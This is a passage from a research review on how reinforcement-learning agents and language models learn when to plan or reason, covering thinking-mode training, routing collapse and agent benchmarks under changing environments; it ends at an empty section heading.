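The effects were much smaller in the other four environments, where the average return was −24.1 with all the inputs, −27.6 without the uncertainty score and −26.8 without the history. Labiosa and Hanna suggest that history and distance can partly replace the score. For example, an agent stuck behind an object stops getting closer to the goal. But the controller did better in Box Push without distance, with a return of −20.9.

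Some controllers do receive the raw state. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues trained a small network to choose how long a planner should search in five games. Three of the games, including Pac-Man and Tetris, continue during the search while a fast policy supplies the moves. The network receives the full game state, some of the planner's internal features and the planner's estimate of how good the position is. It did better than any fixed search time in all five games, so receiving the raw state is no great handicap when a controller is used in conditions like those it was trained in.

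Muppidi and colleagues then ran the game and the agent in real time on separate graphics processors, and the controller still performed well without retraining. This was a modest shift for the controller. Search times no longer exactly matched those in the simulation, but the games and the planner stayed the same.

### A reactive policy that gets better or worse

A controller that responds to uncertainty should plan less as the reactive policy learns. To test this, Labiosa and Hanna trained the controller and the policy together in Box Push, DoorKey and Maze. The agent stored the moves from its plans and regularly trained the policy's four networks on them. Because the controller called for plans where the networks were uncertain, the stored moves gave them examples of what to do in those situations. As their uncertainty fell, the controller planned less, until control was fully reactive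 in all three environments. By then the reactive policy had learned the tasks, so planning would only have added time.

However, the controller kept training throughout, so its rule for when to plan may have changed. The experiment can't distinguish this from a fixed rule applied to a falling uncertainty score.

Labiosa and Hanna also varied the penalty for planning, from α = 0.1 to α = 5, and found that controllers planned less when it was higher. They trained controllers at each penalty, so they did not test how a controller responds when the penalty changes after training. Because the inputs do not include the penalty, a controller trained at α = 0.1 and then frozen would make the same choices for the same inputs if α rose to 5, although the total penalty for a ten-move plan would rise from 11 to 60. This would be metacontrol misgeneralization that leads to too much planning, while lowering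 α after training would lead to too little.

Labiosa and Hanna leave open whether their controller could adjust to a reactive policy that gets worse. They mention that the policy might get worse if the networks are too small to represent good responses to every situation, or if they forget earlier training as they learn new things. If forgetting raises the uncertainty score, a controller that still plans when the score is high will start planning again. But a controller that keeps training through a long period of low uncertainty gets no training on high scores, and may end up reacting regardless of the score.

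A stale cache is harder to detect. If the goal moves but the networks' inputs barely change, all four may output the old move with high confidence, and the score will stay low. The distance to the goal might still reveal the mistake if the agent measures it to the new goal.

### When, where and how to plan

In Labiosa and Hanna's environments, a plan of a given length carries the same penalty wherever the agent makes it. In *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026) studied agents for which the penalty depends on location. Their RadWorld environment is a grid with a different level of radiation in each cell. A robot crossing it is exposed both when it moves and when it stops to plan, so it should plan in safe cells and keep moving through the others.

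At each step, the controller either runs the planner a little longer or has the robot take the action the planner currently recommends, so it decides when and where the robot plans. When it runs the planner, it also picks a setting that trades plan quality against speed. Its inputs include the robot's state, statistics about the planner's progress, a summary of the problem and the planner's estimate of the total cost if the robot pauses now. The controller learned the long-run cost of each choice from 10,000 randomly generated problems, and Budd and colleagues tested it on 1,000 new ones.

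They compared the new controller with Lin's method, which considers only the benefit of one more step of planning, and with a learned controller that can plan only at the start. They measured excess cost, which is the total cost minus the cost of a perfect plan with no planning cost added. In RadWorld, excess cost was 2.4 times as high with Lin's method as with the new controller, and 2.9 times as high with the controller that planned only at the start.

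The comparison with Lin's method shows the value of looking ahead for a better place to plan. Suppose a plan would reduce the robot's radiation exposure by 20 units, but making it would add 15 units in the present cell and only 3 in a cell further along. A controller that compares only planning now with not planning finds a gain of 5 and stops to plan. Waiting would give a gain of 17 if the plan were just as useful later. In one of the test runs, the learned controller planned for four steps at the start, moved to a cell with little radiation and planned for longer there, then planned for only one more step on a journey of 80 steps.

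The other environment is a racetrack with two finish lines. An obstacle may block the nearer one, and the car can detect it only on arrival. The sensible approach is to make a simple plan for reaching the nearer line, and to work out the harder route to the other only if the way is blocked. The controller spent more time planning when there was an obstacle, and did some of that planning after the car had reached it. Excess cost was 37% higher with Lin's method than with the controller, 30% higher with planning only at the start, and 51% higher with the best fixed ratio of planning to acting.

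The controller had met blocked finish lines throughout its training, so its replanning at an obstacle was not a response to a shift in conditions. The 1,000 test problems in each environment also came from the same random generator as the training problems. The tests show that the controller can handle new problems of a familiar kind. Budd and colleagues assume that its training problems are representative of those it will face.

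An earlier paper by Budd, Lacerda and Hawes, *Stop! Planner Time* (2024), trained a controller that plans only at the start. Each problem set a random penalty between 0 and 10 for each planning step, and the controller received this penalty as an input. On new problems, it stopped planning sooner when the penalty was higher. In one of the two environments, a search for undersea treasure, removing the penalty and the rest of the problem summary hurt performance more than removing any other component. So a controller can adjust immediately to a new penalty if it receives the penalty as an input and has trained on a suitable range, though a penalty of 50 would still fall outside the range used here.

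Budd and colleagues (2026) also proved a limit on how much a controller can lose by working from summaries instead of complete information. Suppose that situations with the same summary never differ by more than ε in the true long-run cost of any choice. The loss is then at most

2 ε C H²

where C is the highest cost of a single step and H is the largest expected number of steps to the goal. With C = 1, H = 80 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 128, although the whole journey would cost at most 80 on average. The result can guide the choice of inputs, but it gives little practical assurance. It also shows how a shift can harm a controller whose inputs once served it well. If two situations with the same summary used to need the same amount of planning and now need different amounts, ε has grown, and no rule based on that summary can be right for both.

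Another drawback of separating the controller from the planner is that the controller can wait for a safe cell on the robot's route but cannot make the planner add a detour to one.

### What an accurate world model leaves untested

Labiosa and Hanna, and Budd and colleagues, give the planner an accurate model of the environment. Even the racetrack car's model correctly includes both possibilities, a clear finish line and a blocked one. Planning in these experiments can run too long or stop too soon, but it never relies on a wrong model. The controller therefore has to learn whether more planning is worth the time, but doesn't have to learn whether to trust the result.

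When the environment changes, the planner's model may become as outdated as the reactive policy. Labiosa and Hanna's uncertainty score covers only the reactive policy, so their controller could request plans from a model that no longer matches the environment. The agent could then follow a faulty plan for up to 15 moves before the controller could choose again. They cite earlier research in which learned models coped better than reactive policies outside their training, but their own experiments do not include a learned model.

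The closest test of planning with a faulty model is an experiment that added random errors to the agent's actions. A low level of error reduced the share of long plans from roughly 20% to 5%, since mistakes build up over a long plan. But the controllers had trained with these errors, and occasional random errors are a different problem from a model that is wrong in the same way every time.

Jensen and colleagues' network had to learn its own world model, and in each round it could only guess where the goal was until it found it. It planned more towards the end of its search, when fewer squares remained, as people did. This suggests that it had learned to plan less when its model was of little use. But the goal's location was unknown at the start of every round, so this uncertainty was normal for the network, and it never encountered a model that made confident but wrong predictions.

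Budd and colleagues say that controlling planning under an uncertain model is largely an open problem. The existing work they cite covers only small bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown rewards.

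## Training language models to decide when to think

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over all possible tokens. Developers can therefore turn the decision to think into a choice of token. In many models, a special marker opens a block of reasoning and another closes it. After the opening marker, the model can either work through the problem before answering or close the block at once and answer directly. The metacontrol policy is the probability the model gives each possible first token in the block, given the question. A single network then acts as the reactive policy, planner and controller, which were separate in Labiosa and Hanna's agent.

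Reinforcement learning adjusts that probability based on the scores a program gives the model's answers. Developers can also subtract a penalty for each token of thinking. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, 2,000 tokens of reasoning lower the score by 0.2, so thinking is worthwhile only if it raises the answer's expected score by more than 0.2.

Reasoning about a mathematics problem isn't always planning, because there may be no actions to simulate. A language model's reasoning when it plays a game is closer to planning.

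### Planning in a survival game

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, trained language models to decide at each step of a game whether to write a new plan. If the agent's output begins with a marker for a plan, it writes the plan and then its next action. Otherwise it writes only the action and carries on with its existing plan, which serves as a cache. The benefit of replacing that cache is the planning advantage,

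A_plan = E[V(new plan) − V(existing plan)]

where V is the future reward the agent can expect under a plan, and E averages over the plans it might write. Planning is worthwhile if this advantage exceeds

C_plan = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

The token cost is proportional to the plan's length. The latency cost is the harm from delay, which is zero here because the games wait for the player. The noise cost is the harm from changing course too often. It rises with more frequent planning and falls with better plans. The method of Callaway and colleagues had no noise cost, because it assumed that more thinking never makes decisions worse on average.

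The agent never calculates these quantities. In the training objective, its reward is the game reward minus a penalty for the tokens in each plan. Harmful replanning needs no separate penalty because it already lowers the game reward.

A plan tends to lose value as the game goes on, which Paglieri and colleagues call plan drift. Detailed plans go out of date faster than general ones, and an unexpected event can make a plan obsolete at once.

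The main test was Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights off creatures. Paglieri and colleagues first had Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, play without training on the game. It did best when it planned every four steps. In a second task, the agent had to find its way through a network of points while seeing only those nearby. Agents that planned at every step doubled back the most, apparently because they kept changing their plans. Agents that never planned also doubled back often.

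How often a model should plan depends on the model and the task. A smaller Llama model with 8 billion parameters did worse in Crafter the more it planned, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the network task when it planned rarely or not at all. These results fit the idea that planning adds noise, since frequent planning does more harm when the plans are poor and helps less when the task is easy.

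Models told to plan only when necessary tended to plan either always or never, so Paglieri and colleagues trained the 8B model in two stages. It first learned to imitate 1,024 games in which the 70B model planned every 2 to 12 steps. It was then trained with reinforcement learning in Crafter. For comparison, some agents learned from the same games with the plans removed, and others skipped the imitation stage.

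| Model and training | Planning | Score | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, no training on the game | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B, no training on the game | Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B, no training on the game | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B, reinforcement only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| 8B, reinforcement only | When it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| 8B, imitation then reinforcement | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
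| 8B, imitation then reinforcement | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

The fully trained 8B agent slightly outscored the best 70B agent while using 85% fewer tokens. But only the 8B agent had practised Crafter, so the result doesn't show that choosing when to plan makes up for a smaller network. A fairer comparison is between the two 8B agents that had both stages of training, and the one that could plan scored much higher. Without the imitation stage, being able to plan lowered the score, so an agent needs to be able to write useful plans before it can learn when to write them.

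Reinforcement learning also improved the timing of plans, though many still seemed to serve little purpose. Another language model judged whether the agent completed each plan within 15 steps or replaced it for a good reason, such as the arrival of a monster. The share completed rose from 16% to 20%, and the share replaced for a good reason rose from 35% to 41%. That left about 39% of plans in neither group after training.

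### Fewer plans, similar scores

In early experiments, Paglieri and colleagues penalised invalid actions, long outputs and frequent planning, and the agents often stopped planning entirely. After the researchers removed these penalties, agents still learned to plan less often and more briefly as they improved. When the researchers loosened a limit on how far training could move the model from its starting point, the agent planned only once, at the start of each game.

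In a later experiment, Paglieri and colleagues compared agents trained with no penalty for planning and with penalties of 0.001 and 0.005 per planning token. At the higher penalty, a 100-token plan lowers the reward by 0.5. The penalties made agents plan less often and more briefly, but their game scores hardly changed. The researchers suggest that training had built planning into the agents' weights, so they could act well without writing a plan first.

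The penalty for planning may instead have removed mainly the plans that didn't help. Or writing plans may help an agent learn the game but matter less afterwards. Blocking all plans in a trained agent, as Jensen and colleagues did with their maze networks, would help distinguish these explanations. If the score stayed the same, the agent no longer needed written plans in that game.

Absorbed planning could be a weakness after a shift. Suppose the game changed so that a pickaxe required different materials. An agent that plans in writing could use the new recipe as soon as it read about it. An agent that has absorbed the old sequence of actions might keep collecting the old materials, and its rule for when to think would also be out of date, because the penalty for planning would have taught it not to stop and plan. But the weights might contain a more general ability to look ahead without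 writing, which could cope with the new recipe. Paglieri and colleagues tested their trained agents only in Crafter with its usual rules, so their results don't show which would happen.

Written plans also let people redirect an agent. When a person wrote the plans, the fully trained agent eventually collected a diamond and completed the game, which no agent did on its own. Paglieri and colleagues argue that explicit plans are indispensable for this kind of control, even when an agent can perform well without them.

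### Choosing a thinking mode

Most other research on this decision concerns single questions, where the model chooses between thinking first and answering at once. Later work followed two methods from 2025. One of them, *AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), began by comparing the two modes in a 7B model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. Skipping the reasoning made little difference to accuracy on the three easiest levels, and slightly improved it on the easiest.

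Their training gives 1 point for a correct answer and a bonus of δ for skipping the reasoning. It therefore favours thinking on a question only if

accuracy with thinking − accuracy without thinking > δ

This is the value of computation with a fixed penalty for thinking. With δ = 0.05, the model should answer at once if thinking would raise its chance of being right from 90% to 93%, but should think if thinking would raise that chance from 60% to 93%. On three sets of mathematics problems, a 1.5B model trained this way gave 53% shorter answers on average, and its accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points.

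The penalty for thinking longer is the same no matter how much depends on the answer. An increase in accuracy from 90% to 93% may not be worth the wait on a homework problem but could matter a great deal in a calculation for a bridge. If the model learned when to think from homework problems, this training would not teach it to think longer about the bridge calculation.

Fang, Ma and Wang (2025), in *Thinkless*, used two control tokens, one for a short answer and one for long reasoning. They first trained the model on pairs of long and short answers to the same questions, so that it could write both. During reinforcement learning, the reward was 1 for a correct short answer, slightly less for a correct long answer, and −1 for any wrong answer.

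This deduction applies only to correct answers, so the average penalty for thinking is smaller on hard problems. If the deduction is 0.2 and long reasoning succeeds 90% of the time, its average reward is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.62. A short answer gets the same average reward if it is right 81% of the time, so thinking must improve accuracy by at least 9 percentage points to justify the deduction. If long reasoning succeeds only 30% of the time, the required improvement is just 3 points.

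Several methods from 2026 refine these designs. *When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also controls how long the model thinks once it has started. It gives a bonus for correct answers that shrinks as the reasoning gets longer, and faster on questions that an earlier version of the model usually got right. *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies reinforcement only to the first token of the answer. By the paper's estimate, this takes about 2% of the computing that AdaptThink needs.

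### How one mode drives out the other

Training often produces a model that uses the same mode for everything, which researchers call routing collapse. The usual training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to one question, and GRPO makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to an easy question, four with thinking and four without, and all eight are correct. The answers without thinking get a reward of 1 and the longer ones with thinking get 0.8, so the average is 0.9. Because the answers with thinking score 0.1 below average, training discourages thinking even though it led to correct answers. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a cause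 of collapse.

Ordinary GRPO then divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which here is also 0.1, so the adjusted differences are +1 and −1. They would be the same if four answers had earned 1 for being right and four had earned 0 for being wrong. A small saving in tokens therefore affects training as strongly as the difference between right and wrong.

Answer length adds another bias. GRPO averages the update over all tokens in an answer, so the token that sets the mode has a weight of about 1/500 in a 500-token answer and 1/5,000 in a 5,000-token answer. The model therefore learns when to think mostly from its short answers.

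These small advantages compound, because training reinforces the more common mode more often, which makes it more common still. If the model comes to think on only 1% of its answers, just 8% of groups of eight will contain any answer with thinking. In the other groups, the model answers every time without thinking, so comparing the answers can't show whether thinking would have helped.

A model learning when to think can collapse into always reasoning at length or always reasoning briefly. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, tried to train a model to choose between short and long reasoning in Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. In every configuration, the model settled on one mode within 30 to 50 training steps. It always chose long reasoning when there was no bonus for short reasoning, and always chose short when the bonus was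 too large. The task gave the model almost nothing to learn about when to think longer, because correct solutions were short and more thinking rarely fixed a failed attempt.

Training can favour thinking even when the reward ignores the choice of mode. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports that the answers GRPO reinforces resemble thinking-mode answers more than the answers it penalises do, and that a single training step moved the model slightly towards thinking mode. Reinforcement learning therefore has no general tendency to make models undervalue thinking. Whether it favours thinking depends on the rewards, the penalties and how the algorithm combines them.

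Researchers prevent collapse mainly by making the model keep trying both modes. Zhang and colleagues start half of all training answers in each mode. Fang and colleagues give the control token a fixed weight regardless of the answer's length. Xu and colleagues add a small bonus to correct short answers without penalising correct long ones, and multiply the control token's weight by ten. At the token's ordinary weight, the mix of modes hardly changed, and at much higher weights, the model assigned too many solvable problems to thinking mode.

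After Countdown, Kassenaar and colleagues switched to competition mathematics and three modes of reasoning: quick, brief and long. A correct quick or brief answer started with a higher reward, but the reward shrank with each token, so each mode was best for a certain range of lengths. For the first 45 steps, they forced some answers into each mode. They also marked quick and brief answers as wrong if they ran past a limit, and adjusted the training signal to favour underused modes. By the end, the model used quick reasoning for 20% of its answers, brief for 32% and long for 47%. The adjustment had faded to zero only five steps before training stopped, so it is uncertain whether the balance would last.

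The limits on length also keep the modes distinct. In the failed Countdown experiment, answers labelled short were about 1,000 tokens long, the same as those labelled long. Shim and colleagues found something similar when they tested Thinkless on AIME 2024, a much harder mathematics competition. The few answers without a thinking block were all wrong and averaged 18,897 tokens, compared with 10,861 for those with one. A low thinking rate therefore doesn't always mean that a model generates fewer tokens.

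### Do models think more about harder problems?

Language models trained to decide when to think usually do so more often on harder mathematics problems. The 1.5B model trained by Fang and colleagues used thinking on 13% of grade-school problems, 52% of the competition problems in MATH-500 and all the AIME 2024 problems. Within MATH-500, the model trained by Shim and colleagues used thinking on about 20% of the easiest problems and more than 70% of the hardest.

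These rates depend on the starting model as well as the method. Shim and colleagues found that an AdaptThink model skipped thinking on 48% of AIME 2024 problems. When Xu and colleagues applied the same method to a different 1.5B model, which they had first trained on examples with and without thinking, that model skipped thinking on only 4%.

Even if a model thinks more often, it may still think too rarely. To judge this, researchers need to know how much better the model would do if it thought. Some of the best evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who trained three models on mathematics and then tested them on mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Each cell shows how often the trained model thought, then its accuracy, and then, in brackets, the accuracy of the original model when it always thinks.

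| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaone4 1.2B | 25.5%: 83.5 (91.0) | 21.9%: 33.8 (54.0) | 61.7%: 36.7 (42.2) | 35.0%: 41.7 (50.8) |
| Qwen3 8B | 25.0%: 90.5 (96.6) | 56.4%: 52.9 (74.4) | 54.7%: 35.4 (49.5) | 67.2%: 55.4 (58.8) |
| Qwen3 32B | 20.4%: 92.1 (97.3) | 61.5%: 63.1 (79.4) | 87.2%: 54.4 (59.1) | 97.6%: 65.0 (66.2) |

The smallest model used thinking slightly less often on AIME problems than on the easier MATH-500 problems, even though its original version solved 54.0% of the AIME problems with thinking and only 21.9% without. The training may be partly responsible, because it compares each mode's success on a question with that mode's average over other questions, not with the other mode's success on the same question. If thinking does worse on a very hard question than it does on average, training can discourage it there even if it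 works better than answering immediately.

Another experiment shows that most of the lost accuracy came from problems the model could still solve but answered without thinking. When Kim and colleagues forced the trained 8B model to think about every problem, its average on three mathematics tests rose from 62.0% to 77.3%, close to the original model's 78.6%. Its average on programming and science rose from 45.4% to 53.8%.

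Whether this is a mistake depends on how much the extra tokens matter to the user. In mathematics, the original model used about 30% more tokens than the trained one. Most users would probably accept that for a gain of 15 points, though someone answering millions of easy questions might not. Developers can also make the model think more often after training by requiring a higher probability before it skips thinking.

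Kim and colleagues report the opposite error in another model, which has 1.5B parameters. It got 89 MATH-500 problems wrong, 73 of them after thinking. They classify all 73 as problems that a short answer would have solved. That is hard to believe, because the original model solved only 67% of MATH-500 without thinking. Some of the 73 were probably too hard in either mode.

### Outside mathematics

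Kim and colleagues complain that most studies rely heavily on mathematics, so it is unclear whether models think at the right times when working on other subjects. Mathematics is convenient because a program can check the answers. Conversations and business decisions seldom have answers to check, so it is harder to measure whether thinking helped.

Kim and colleagues' own results outside mathematics varied. The 8B model lost 14 points on programming, where it skipped thinking on 45% of problems. The 32B model used thinking on nearly all the science questions, although its training had included only mathematics. An unfamiliar subject therefore doesn't always make a model think too little. The researchers conclude that developers may need to adjust the rule separately for each kind of task.

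Xu and colleagues had better results on the same kind of science questions. In their 7B-scale experiments, they also trained only on mathematics. A model trained with their method thought before answering 69% of the science questions. It scored 50.4%, compared with 47.5% for a version that always thought, and its answers were half as long.

A rule can also transfer to easier problems with some loss of accuracy. On grade-school mathematics, the model trained by Kassenaar and colleagues used 76% fewer tokens than the original, but its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 78.1%. That may be a reasonable trade where tokens are expensive, but if accuracy matters more, the model is thinking too little about problems it could solve.

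### Commercial models

Commercial systems also decide when to think, but outsiders know less about how. Xu and colleagues group OpenAI's GPT-5 with systems in which a separate router chooses between a reasoning model and a non-reasoning one before either starts writing. Kim and colleagues describe the routing in GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude as a black box. They cite a 2024 document for Claude, so their description may not apply to its current versions.

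The published experiments on thinking modes mostly used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest had 32 billion. A lab could run the forced-thinking test on a commercial model by comparing its usual answers with the ones it gives when forced to think every time. The difference on each kind of task would show where the model skips thinking that would have helped.

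## Do capable models keep using stored answers after a change?

A model that gives an outdated answer may have failed to detect the change, detected it but not replanned, or made a new plan that doesn't work. A metacontrol policy that undervalues planning could cause any of these failures, because a model that reasons too little may overlook a warning, keep its old plan despite the warning, or accept the first repair it generates. But a model that reasons at length can fail in the same ways, so a wrong answer alone is weak evidence that its policy undervalues planning.

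### Problems that only look familiar

In an old riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The trick is that Friday is his horse. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) removed the trick by having the cowboy leave on Monday, and altered 29 other riddles in the same way. The study tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 100 people on both versions.

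| | Correct on genuine riddles | Correct on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8% came from treating a straightforward question as a trick. People tended to make the opposite mistake, and 57.6% of their errors on genuine riddles came from taking the question at face value.

Memory explains part of the models' pattern. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version, for which the memorised solution was misleading.

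The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because the researchers left out the few trials on which participants already knew the riddle, so most of the people had no stored solution to misapply. Looking for a trick may also be reasonable, since questions of this form nearly always have one. Fascendini and colleagues accept that this could be rational inference, but point out that the models still didn't check whether the particular question needed a trick.

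All nine models answered with their thinking mode off. The results show how stored answers cause errors when a model responds immediately, but not whether these models would have chosen to think, or whether thinking would have helped.

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing that choice. It studied small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, trained on some worked solutions that went straight to the answer and others that stopped to check and backtrack. The first word of a model's reasoning largely determined which kind it wrote. A model made to begin with "Okay" usually checked and backtracked at length, while one made to begin with "To" was more direct. On mathematics tests, a different opening could make the reasoning up to 5.8 times as long.

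When the models chose their own opening, they often chose badly. On arithmetic in unfamiliar number bases, they mostly answered immediately, and forcing them to backtrack raised performance by up to 60%. On simple questions about capital cities, they tended to reason at length, which lowered their performance. One model that had to begin with "Okay" rejected Athens as the capital of Greece and answered Thessaloniki.

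One of the arithmetic problems shows that a model can account for a change in its working and still give the old answer. The problem was to add 66 and 50 in base 7, which uses the digits 0 to 6. In the right-hand column, 6 + 0 is 6. In the next column, 6 + 5 is eleven, which is one seven and four left over, so the answer is 146. The 8B model correctly worked out the one and the four, but then answered 116, the base-10 answer. When it had to begin with "Okay", it converted both numbers to base 10, checked its work and got 146.

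Nguyen and colleagues blame the training examples, which show the approach someone took but not why they chose it. Without that reason, a model may base its choice on irrelevant features of the wording. In a separate experiment, they trained two even smaller models on puzzles where the first step was a choice between two branches. Reordering the facts could change which branch a model took, and the models were highly confident even when they chose the wrong one.

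The evidence from video is more mixed. In *Video-FLAIR*, Kulkarni and Fazli (2026) trained models to choose between answering directly, reasoning concisely and reasoning deeply about images and videos. On questions that require linking clues across a video, the models' choices matched GPT-5.5's separate judgement 72% of the time. Most disagreements concerned social situations and hints that seem to need one step but depend on evidence from several frames. They conclude that the models can use deeper reasoning too rarely on such questions.

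GPT-5.5's judgement doesn't prove that deeper reasoning would have helped. When Kulkarni and Fazli forced deep reasoning on video questions for which the model had chosen concise reasoning, accuracy fell from 50% to 44%. Doing the same on a set of image questions raised accuracy from 27% to 31% but used 8.8 times as many tokens. The test did not separate the social questions from the rest, so deeper reasoning may still help on those.

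### Planning with outdated values

Even an agent that plans can act on outdated values. In *The LoCA Regret* (2020), van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues introduced a test of how well agents adapt to a local change. An agent first learns its way around an environment with two exits, one worth 4 points and the other worth 2. The value of the better exit then drops to 1, but the agent experiences this only when it starts near that exit. Finally, the researchers start the agent anywhere in the environment. An agent that planned far enough ahead with an accurate model would now go to the other exit from almost everywhere.

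MuZero, which searches ahead with a learned model, fell well short of this. It relied on stored values for everything beyond its search, and the values for distant places were out of date.

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) found similar failures in PlaNet and DreamerV2, two other agents that learn a model of their environment. Part of the difficulty was that an agent that keeps old experience goes on learning the old reward, while one that discards it may forget the rest of the environment. A modified version of a simpler method adapted well, so the weakness isn't inherent in planning.

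These agents did not have to decide whether to plan, so their failures are not errors of metacontrol.

### When the surroundings differ from what the agent expects

Language-model agents bring expectations from training to every new task. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one of those expectations is false. Their agents type commands into a computer. For each task, an automated system built on GPT-5.5 examined successful solutions, found something they relied on and changed it. For example, if a solution saved its result in a certain folder, the system might make that folder read-only. It kept the changed task only if the original solution now failed and GPT-5.5 could still find another that worked.

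The instructions and the grading stayed the same, and nobody told the agents about the change. The change was in place from the start, so only the agents' expectations were out of date, not their observations. The table gives success rates on 140 pairs of tasks from one of three collections.

| Model | Usual task | Changed task | Changed as a share of usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 77% |
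| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 66% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 37% |
| Grok 4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 49% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 37% |

Every model also did worse on the changed tasks in the other two collections. The average score fell from 63.6% to 37.6% in one and from 56.2% to 39.8% in the other.

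Failure to notice the change explains only some of this. Singh and colleagues used a judge based on GPT-5.5 to label each step of the agents' attempts. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 recognised the change about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of attempts. But GPT-5.5 correctly diagnosed it in 78.5% of attempts and revised its strategy in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok. Grok therefore fell behind mainly in diagnosing the change. In general, the models that adapted poorly were more likely to repeat an approach that had just failed.

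To test whether the changed tasks were simply harder, Singh and colleagues told the agents exactly what had changed but not what to do about it. This recovered 71.7% of the lost performance on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. Most of the loss therefore came from having to discover the change and recover from it. The rest reflects harder tasks or poor new plans.

Singh and colleagues also varied how much three of the models reasoned between actions. Raising GPT-5.4-mini from low to high effort increased its success by 9.1 percentage points on the usual tasks and by 20.4 points on the changed ones. If the extra reasoning carried a penalty equivalent to 15 percentage points of success, it would be worthwhile only on the changed tasks. A metacontrol policy trained only on the usual tasks would then choose too little reasoning after the change.

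The benefit was less clear in the other models. Raising the effort from low to high added 9.2 points on the usual tasks and 13.1 on the changed ones for GPT-OSS 120B. For Kimi 2.6, it added 1.7 points on the usual tasks but subtracted 1.9 on the changed ones. Some of the contrast for GPT-5.4-mini may be because it already solved most of the usual tasks and had less room to improve on them. The researchers also set the effort themselves, so the results don't show whether an agent free to choose would think more after an unexpected error.

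### Changes in the middle of a task

A different problem arises when the world changes while an agent is working, because the agent's own recent observations become outdated. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 227 tasks in which an event partway through ruins the original plan. For example, prices may change while an agent is buying the cheapest flight. In some tasks the goal becomes impossible, and the agent has to recognise this and tell the user.

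Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall in these tests, published in May 2026, at 35.39%. GPT-5.4-mini scored 12.92%. Hui and colleagues also gave three models eight attempts at each task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The best of the three still solved fewer than half of the tasks.

The tasks are hard even when nothing changes, so these scores don't measure the effect of change alone. But Hui and colleagues also tested four models on versions without the disruptive events, and all four did better. The models' ranking also changed, so the best model in a stable environment isn't necessarily the best at adapting.

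Hui and colleagues compared failed attempts with successful ones and found several kinds of failure. Many agents kept to the old plan, including one that repeatedly tried to use a blocked route. Others noticed that something had gone wrong but misunderstood it. One mistook a regulatory restriction for a technical fault and tried the wrong remedy. Others changed their plan reasonably but never checked the result. One moved resources to where people needed them but didn't check whether there were enough.

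Turning on thinking mode substantially improved the scores of Claude, DeepSeek and GLM models, so some of their failures without it came from too little reasoning. It made almost no difference to a Qwen model's scores. Agents scored lower without the simulated user, whom they could ask for clarification, and often got stuck repeating failed steps.

A new goal should be easier to notice than a new price, because the user usually announces it. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) provides 2,835 task sequences for testing agents whose users change their goals mid-conversation. It measures an agent's success rate, how long it takes to recover from the change, and how many of its tool calls are redundant. The last two measures can distinguish an agent that switches promptly from one that reaches the right result only after more work on the old goal. Rana and colleagues conclude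 that high accuracy doesn't guarantee that an agent copes well when goals change.

Such a test needs careful design, because a task with a change of goal may be harder for other reasons. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) matches the final goal across tasks with and without an explicit correction along the way, so if an agent does worse after the correction, the difficulty of the final goal can't be the reason. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a grid puzzle in which hazards can spread, the dynamics can change and the agent can suddenly be moved. Getting information carries a penalty, as it did in the spider game, so researchers can see whether the agent considers checking worthwhile.

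A good new plan is also easy to mistake for a bad one. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) compared plans written by people with the plans agents made before and after exploring websites. After replanning, the share of agents' plans that perfectly matched the human plan fell from 60.6% to 56.1% for plans in ordinary language, and from 67.7% to 59.0% for plans in PDDL, a formal planning language. Yet the agents completed significantly more of their subgoals with the new plans. The websites had not changed, but after a change, too, a plan that departs from the expected one may fit the real situation better.

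### Memorised answers, inattention and wrong goals

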